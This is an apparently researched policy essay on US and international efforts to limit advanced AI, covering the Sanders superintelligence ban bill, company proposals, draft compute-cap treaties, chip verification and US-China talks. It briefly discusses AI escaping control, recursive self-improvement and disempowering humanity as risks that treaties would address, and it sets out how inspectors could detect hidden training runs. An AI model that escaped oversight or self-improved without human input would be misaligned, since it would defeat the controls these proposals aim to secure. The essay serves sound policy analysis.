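The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. In November, communities across the United States voted on whether to restrict data centres, and most chose restrictions, though counts differ. Sanders said that 46 of 47 had chosen a moratorium or limits, and Giella gives the same numbers. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count reported by Tom's Hardware, in which about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 measures in total. The two counts may define a restriction differently.

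Landes argues that these votes are weak evidence of public opinion on advanced AI, since the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A town can reject a data centre without taking a position on whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and the company can usually build somewhere else. Gallup's 70 percent has the same limitation, because it concerns construction in the respondent's own area.

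Sanders has tried to link data centres to AI safety. His March bill with Ocasio-Cortez would stop new AI data centres until Congress has passed national safeguards, including assurance that AI is "safe and effective" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). This is reasonable politics, since electricity bills are easier to campaign on than a remote catastrophe. But support based on electricity bills could disappear if companies paid them, and the White House has already obtained voluntary commitments from companies on power supply and infrastructure costs. Public interest in nuclear weapons similarly declined once testing moved underground after 1963.

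### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version as H.R. 10538. The legislation would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and could review models.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary that went with the announcement, used a wider definition than the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

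| | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with human performance | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Range of abilities | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Other systems covered | Those able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Those able to destroy or disempower humanity |

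The difference could decide whether the ban applies to a distant technology or to products already on sale. One could argue that the best systems of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is much harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains. Even the narrower version leaves much to judgement. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes, computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when a long series of improvements had gone too far. The second test is also difficult, because a developer may not learn that a system could disempower humanity until after building it.

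The pause uses a simpler measure. According to Landes, it would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each effectively performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this total in about 12 days. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the threshold is low by 2026 standards. An earlier Senate proposal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to a summary on the website Congress Docket.

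Counting operations lets a company know before it starts training whether the rule applies, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous system might eventually fall below the threshold. The bill partly allows for this by also restricting particular abilities. Casar said it targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and would prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

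The bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers, and for individuals outside companies, who violated it recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve. The department could order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or shut it down.

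The clause on international agreements would make it American policy to seek such agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline and does not describe what a treaty should contain. Pell's 1973 resolution on weather modification, by contrast, included a draft text. If the clause became law, a president who disliked the idea would still have to explain why talks had not begun.

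### The White House position

Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His administration treats advanced AI as part of a strategic competition with China. On this view, if the United States stops and China does not, Americans lose their lead and nobody becomes safer.

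This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, and critics of the Sanders bill also raise it. Landes writes that a pause without a parallel international agreement could help adversaries without reducing the underlying risk. The objection is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, if each country can check that the other is complying. Trump's government has agreed to talks with Beijing on AI, but he has not proposed a shared limit.

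At home the administration has preferred voluntary promises. In late September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding". In it, the signers say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government criticizes this wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The only firm commitment he found was that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices.

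The accord still has some value for supporters of regulation because it put the president and six companies on record as accepting that AI developers should have controls and audits, which a later law could make compulsory. The administration may also be moving away from purely voluntary measures. Inshe.tv reports that the White House has since required companies to report failures in their most advanced systems.

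### What the companies proposed in November

On Monday 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. According to Phillips, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve the next one. Common Dreams overstated this as a halt to the development of Anthropic's most advanced models. Others in the industry immediately attacked the proposal.

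The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that shared standards were essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind their competitors. On Tuesday Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a large Amazon model that anyone can download and modify. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copied it.

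OpenAI and Sanders both talk about limits, but OpenAI's limit would rise as safety techniques improved, so a company could eventually build superintelligence with permission. Sanders would forbid superintelligence permanently. The bill's pause on less powerful systems is closer to OpenAI's plan, since companies could resume once regulators had approved their safeguards.

Sanders does not trust the executives' motives, and his office complained in September that no company had backed its warnings with meaningful steps. Anthropic's delay is at least a small voluntary sacrifice. The leading companies could also gain from strict rules that smaller rivals found hard to meet. DuPont had commercial reasons for accepting limits on CFCs in 1986, but its support still helped the ozone treaty. The AI companies' motives matter less for a ratification vote than whether they would lobby for a binding text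 after reading it, which none has yet had to decide.

### The new Congress and the speech of 2 December

Democrats won control of the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Republicans had gone into the elections with 53 seats to the Democrats' 47. Scripps News first projected a Democratic majority of at least 51 to 49. A later count in Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) gave the Democrats at least 54 seats and the Republicans 44, with two undecided. The Democrats had taken seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas.

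In a speech to the Senate on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. No vote followed, and the bill had not moved since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

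A bill lapses when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to introduce his again in January. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor, and he expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI. But if the bill goes to the Commerce Committee again, that committee's members will decide whether to send it to the floor. With 54 seats, the Democrats would need at least six Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and more to approve a treaty. Some Democrats may also hesitate over 20-year prison sentences. If both chambers passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

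## Draft AI treaties and talks between governments, 2023–2026

The Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence. The United States has already signed a much milder AI treaty, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature in September 2024. That treaty does not limit how capable AI systems may become. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would set such limits, but the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

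### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments spent two years negotiating the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The European Union and 11 countries outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, took part. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, countries that join must keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions. They must also set rules on transparency and oversight, such as labelling AI-generated content.

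The exemptions are wide. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government decides how to address risks from other companies. According to declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the main obligations to companies directly, the EU will rely on its existing AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. A company training the most advanced models might face no new duties unless its own government chose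 to impose them.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to Eunews. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. In late October the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but no other ratification, and none seems to have followed by early December.

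The EU counts toward the five ratifications the convention needs but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the other four must come from members. No EU country has signed separately. The most likely candidates are therefore the 15 Council members outside the EU that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four of them had ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would have taken effect in April 2027.

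Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain the delay. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. A government improves its reputation by signing. To ratify, it may need a parliamentary vote, legal reviews and new domestic rules. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its members would start interpreting the text and monitoring compliance. But two years is not unusually slow. Kelley and Pevehouse found that American presidents have taken 1.8 years on average just to send a multilateral treaty to the Senate.

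In July 2026, 29 states signed a newer, China-led agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the number of signatories later rose to 38. Klerk, a Russian business site, describes its purpose as sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and bringing AI into industry and medicine, none of which restricts AI. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk says both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November, so it may have confused the two.

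### Two drafts that would limit advanced AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a short draft treaty that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote it while working at the AI company Conjecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, later published a much longer text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

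Like the pause in the Sanders bill, both drafts set their limits by the number of operations used in training.

| | Miotti's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Developing, owning or using systems above 10^24 operations, and all human-level AI | New training above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 to modify an existing model |
| Allowed under supervision | Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 |
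| Who checks | Governments at first, while they negotiate an international agency | A new agency with its own inspectors |
| What happens to chips | Governments report where large numbers are | Owners move every sizeable cluster to a declared, monitored site |
| First steps | Takes effect 60 days after two states ratify | Members register and move their chips within 120 days of its taking effect |

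Both drafts set a limit of 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and, by outside estimates, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Read literally, Miotti's ban on owning and using systems trained above the limit would take GPT-4 and most of its successors out of service. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 operations, although runs above 10^22 would need the new agency's approval. Legislators would probably find MIRI's draft easier to accept, because voters and businesses would keep the tools they already use.

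Any two states could bring Miotti's treaty into force. This avoids the long wait that a high threshold can cause, but if neither state had an advanced AI industry, the treaty wouldn't affect anyone who trains large models. MIRI wants the major governments to join its draft treaty. The treaty's agency would have a 15-member council, with seats reserved for the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs.

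MIRI's draft also authorises members to take "protective actions" as a last resort against anyone who seems about to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. These could include sabotaging a project through cyber operations. The drafters justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, but lawyers have long disputed whether a country may defend itself before an attack is imminent. An American senator could reasonably object that the clause might allow foreign governments to sabotage a data centre in Virginia.

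Legislators would probably also object to who sets the limits later. The agency's head could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the council could keep the lower threshold in place by majority vote. The United States would have one vote in 15 and no veto. Legislators accepted future cuts of unknown size under the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty gave large users of the chemicals more weight in the decision.

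Training methods keep improving, so the drafters want flexible limits, and MIRI's draft also restricts research on training methods and chip design. Members would have to prohibit some of this research, including publishing or teaching it, and the agency could interview researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. The United States would need new criminal laws to do this, which would probably lead to a challenge under the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. The draft's notes mention a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

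### What inspectors could check

Governments could detect many nuclear tests from a distance, but an illegal training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both were determined to make an agreement work. It recommends relying more on tracking AI chips than on searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips and inspectors can watch their factories.

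| Method | What it could show | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Now, if countries allow access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of violation | Now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | A group can't join a larger training run | After minor changes to existing technology |
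| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the work its owner declared | Under two years for one version |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips have not moved, without a visit | After better protection against tampering |
| Repeating declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | The owner's records are honest | Only once both sides trust such a place |

The slow connections are meant to limit training while still letting people use a model. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only slow connections to anything outside the group. Those connections could carry text answers to users, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training.

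The owner of a data centre would prove that the limit had not been broken by accounting for the chips' time. For example, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips offer 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can show what the chips did for 700,000 of those hours, the remaining 20,000 are too few for a training run of 10^24 operations, which needs at least 280,000. But if 20,000 hours were unaccounted for every month, they would add up to enough for a full run after 14 months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total.

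A low limit makes inspection harder. About 5,000 H100s running at full speed could exceed 10^24 operations in less than three days, so inspectors would have to watch even fairly small data centres. MIRI's draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so one hidden cluster of that size matters little, but someone could secretly link many of them.

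Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed one very soon, although most of the methods they studied require years of research first. This is possible because access can often replace technology. For example, if no technology can yet verify what chips are doing, foreign inspectors can go into the building that houses them.

This would make an early treaty harder to ratify than a later one, because it would depend more on the inspections that governments dislike most. Soviet resistance to such inspections was one reason the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. Research on verification might therefore help ratification as much as enforcement. Governments could fund it before agreeing on any limit, and many of the same tools would help them enforce domestic rules.

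### How an agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end. The treaties mainly set out how long they last and how a dissatisfied country may leave. None defined the point at which its purpose would be achieved and it could lapse.

| Treaty or proposal | Duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least about 14 years | 2 years |
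| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, then extensions of 5 | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited, but no exit in the first 3 years | 1 year |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | No fixed end | 6 months |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 5 years, with an extension of 2 | 4 months |

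Finke imagines that the members of NATO and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI, while some less advanced countries stay out. During the first five years, a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

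Finke found problems with several simpler tests. A fixed end date would let companies prepare to resume at full speed. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger differently from the governments that appointed it.

The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a leading AI data centre, which the fastest builders have done in about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

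A five-year term should make it easier for a doubtful legislator to vote yes. It would avoid the permanence that James Schlesinger criticized in the nuclear test ban in 1999. But supporters would gain less for their effort, because any member could end Finke's cap by refusing to extend it, perhaps under a leader who had never wanted it. An extension might not need another Senate vote. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 without one, because the treaty the Senate had approved already allowed it.

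Easy withdrawal helps with ratification too, but it could weaken the treaty afterwards. If a country has gathered its chips in a few monitored sites, as MIRI proposes, it can restart training there soon after it leaves, whereas replacing a destroyed missile takes much longer. Even after years of compliance, members might fear that a rival was planning to withdraw, which would give each of them a reason to prepare to leave first.

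How a treaty's limits end also affects what happens when experts disagree. According to Finke, MIRI researchers have proposed that one condition for lifting restrictions should be an "established consensus" that methods for keeping superintelligence safe will work. The limits would stay in place while experts disagreed. A senator who thought the danger exaggerated would therefore be approving a rule that could end only after the most worried scientists changed their minds. Under a fixed term, the same senator could wait for the limits to expire, unless supporters persuaded everyone to renew them.

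### A channel for AI incidents

Neither the United States nor China has taken up any of these drafts. After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due by November, and the two countries would also set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

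Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads these talks for the United States. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

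Both countries can pursue these modest aims without ratifying anything, and doing so could still help a later treaty. Specialists who compare testing methods may come to agree on what makes a model dangerous, and a record of honest warnings would give each side some reason to trust the other's declarations. But to use the channel, a government has to admit its own failures to a rival, and without a definition of a serious incident, either side can stay silent without breaking a promise.

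### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

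The agreement is known only from what Bessent said. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, none of the written statements released after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written account of the meeting.

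Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, neither army could use a drone that picks its own targets. A rule for "major" actions would allow such drones and might only prevent an AI system from starting a war. The "major" wording fits American policy better. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

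Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its opponents. He supports the principle behind the agreement but thinks officers under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person could then approve every strike without really deciding anything. Liao wants governments to specify in advance which decisions people must make.

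### Neither government has agreed to slow down

Trump made contradictory statements about regulation in November. According to Frudd, he told Fox News after seeing Xi that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, also mentions the Fox interview. But Trump said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he has rejected any "globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology. He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

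Bessent has been more consistent. He said that the United States must stay ahead, that Chinese models were dangerous and had been used to carry out recent cyber attacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep advancing. He saw no conflict between this position and the military agreement, which he treated as separate from the AI race.

China's position is less clear, because nearly everything known about the Shenzhen talks comes from American officials. Even if Xi wants regulation, as Trump claims, he might not accept a limit on China's own progress. China is trying to catch up in chips, and Bessent said it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy because it wants to develop its own.

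The chip dispute affects the draft treaties. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But the controls can also encourage China to build its own supply, and inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories too. A government that has spent years trying to get round American chip controls may also see a treaty that tracks every chip as another way to hold it back.

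On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France announced a joint call for independent testing of AI models, better reporting of incidents and ways to interrupt a model's operation, according to Libnanews' *Internationale Sicherheit der KI* (2026). Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the announcement included no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general urged countries to put safeguards in place within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

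Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants AI at the top of the agenda.

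## Whether the earlier treaties are a guide to AI, and which routes to ratification are open

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a binding limit on advanced AI, so anyone predicting how legislators would treat one has to reason from other technologies. People who find the record encouraging can argue roughly as follows:

1. Legislators have approved limits on a technology before experts and the public agreed about its dangers.
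2. They did so when its owners gave up little or could soon replace it, the text was narrow, other countries could check compliance or had little to fear from cheating, and the president wanted the treaty.
3. A treaty on AI could meet the same conditions.
4. Legislators could therefore approve it without waiting for agreement.

The table sets five treaties against these conditions and adds a cap on the computing power used to train AI.

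| Treaty | Low cost, or substitutes near? | Narrow text? | Compliance | President | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, underground tests continued | Yes | Detectable from a distance | Kennedy campaigned for it | 80–19 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, the stockpile was gone | No, it covered the whole class | No inspectors, but officials thought cheating mattered little | Nixon gave up the weapons, Ford sought consent | 90–0 |
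| Ozone, 1987 | Substitutes were near | Yes, a few chemicals | Governments reported their own figures | Reagan approved it after a dispute among his officials | 83–0 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | No inspectors, but cheating mattered little | Clinton submitted it without urgency | Consent in 2008 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Disputed | No, it banned every test permanently | Very small tests might escape detection | Clinton campaigned late | 48–51 |
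| Cap on AI training | No | Possible | Possible, with intrusive inspections | Trump opposes limits | No treaty to vote on |

All four treaties that the Senate approved met the condition on cost, but they did not all meet the others. The ban on biological weapons had a sweeping text, and the laser ban was approved with little help from any president. AI does badly on cost, which may be the condition that matters most.

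The table is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it has only five cases and we already know how each one ended. Most opponents of the comprehensive test ban did not want to resume testing, so one could fairly say that the treaty required the country to give up little, and the argument would then have predicted approval. But senators worried about what the country might need later. They would probably also judge an AI treaty by what future systems might be worth.

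How much a treaty would hurt those it restricts also depends on what limits they would face without it. American makers of CFCs accepted a treaty partly because they expected limits at home anyway. If Congress restricted AI companies, they would have a similar reason to want a treaty that bound their Chinese competitors. But domestic limits would not remove the military objection to a treaty, since the administration wants to keep its lead over China.

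Governments sometimes give up useful weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that most states have refrained from using poison gas, even though the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their sight and spoil their aim. They also think arms control is easier when few countries have to agree. This helps the case for an AI treaty for now, because only a few countries can train the most advanced models.

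Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Governments can therefore agree to a treaty without inspectors, but if a secret AI project could give one country a decisive advantage, senators would have good reason to insist on inspections.

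### Is AI too different?

The nuclear comparison has many critics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the objections to doing so. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build it, that software is hard to detect, and that the technology changes quickly. They also argue that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

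Hatz replies that researchers can learn from nuclear history even if AI is nothing like a bomb. The comparison gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show them what to avoid. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. On this view, China is unlikely to accept a cap that keeps the United States ahead.

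This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify predicting how the Senate would vote on an AI treaty. The Senate's approval of the test ban in 1963 is a reason to expect the same for an AI treaty only if the two are alike in whatever persuaded senators then, and the differences between them matter a great deal for that comparison.

Some of the objections apply only to nuclear weapons. Governments restricted CFCs and industrial chemicals even though private companies made them and they had many ordinary uses, so private ownership alone does not make a treaty impossible. Commercial value is a bigger problem, because AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas DuPont earned little from CFCs. AI is also harder to define than a chemical, and the talks on autonomous weapons show how much trouble that can cause.

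Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, looks at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track. The looser arrangements that grew up around the internet might suit AI that poses little risk.

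The history of encryption controls is mainly a warning for AI. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, but determined users still obtained it, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some products also included a deliberately weakened version for export, which left security flaws. Engineers were still finding such flaws in 2023, in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

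Genetic engineering is a more hopeful example, though it involved no treaty. In the 1970s scientists who feared that modified microbes might cause cancer voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created babies from edited embryos, which broke Chinese rules. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him.

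In Vermeer's terms, a cap on AI training relies on AI continuing to resemble nuclear technology. It can work while the most advanced models need thousands of chips that inspectors can count. If training becomes much cheaper, or companies release powerful models for anyone to copy, encryption becomes the closer comparison. Hatz notes that computer chips are already harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that the release of a trained model has no counterpart in nuclear history.

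Inspectors also have no test that can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. By contrast, inspectors under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles measured the neutrons coming from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A cap on computing power avoids the need for a test for harm, but computing power is only a rough measure of danger.

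Vermeer doubts that the public will ever fear AI as it fears nuclear technology. People had seen what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and descriptions of an AI catastrophe are much less concrete. But ratification doesn't always depend on public fear, since countries ratified the treaties on germ weapons and blinding lasers with little public attention. Those treaties required few sacrifices, however. A treaty that required large ones would probably need more public support to overcome the companies and officials who opposed it.

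### Would a disaster bring agreement?

Many supporters of an AI treaty expect a serious accident to change minds. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical future in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, delete every copy and conclude that worse is coming. The governments then agree to limit the size of new training runs and to verify each other's compliance. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicted that errors by military AI would keep killing people until one was catastrophic enough to make everyone reconsider.

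Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a disaster would not slow the race. In his mathematical model, two competitors each try to be the first to deploy an AI system as capable as a person. The winner gets nearly all the benefit, but if the system goes wrong, both suffer equally, whichever of them built it.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the winner's prize is worth 100 and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 2,000. Each side's expected loss from the disaster is then 200. A warning event convinces both sides that the disaster would be twice as bad.

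| Outcome for one competitor | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 100 − 200 = −100 | 100 − 400 = −300 |
| Its rival deploys first | 0 − 200 = −200 | 0 − 400 = −400 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

A competitor that expects its rival to deploy is better off by 100 if it deploys first, both before and after the warning. The harm from the disaster is the same in both outcomes, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each side therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

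The last row supports a treaty, because an agreement that stopped both sides would save the first to deploy 100 before the warning and 300 after it. A disaster might therefore not make a country any more willing to hold back alone, but it might make a joint agreement much more attractive, provided that each side could trust the other to keep it. Tan also discusses a paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that models the decision before a race begins. In their model, both sides can settle into cooperation if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

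So the disagreement is largely about whether countries can still choose not to race. Tan assumes that the race has started and that coming second is worth almost nothing. The second assumption seems too strong for the AI of 2026, since several companies sell competing models, but it might be true of a system that could design weapons or disable an enemy's defences. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, and sharing the winner's prize.

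A warning also has to be believable. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories each have private evidence of danger, but neither acts on it soon enough because each fears falling behind. Each also suspects the other of exaggerating the risk to slow its rival down. Governments could be suspicious for the same reason. Chinese officials, for example, may not believe American warnings about AI while the United States is restricting China's supply of chips. A public disaster would be harder to dismiss than a laboratory's test results, though governments could still dispute what caused it.

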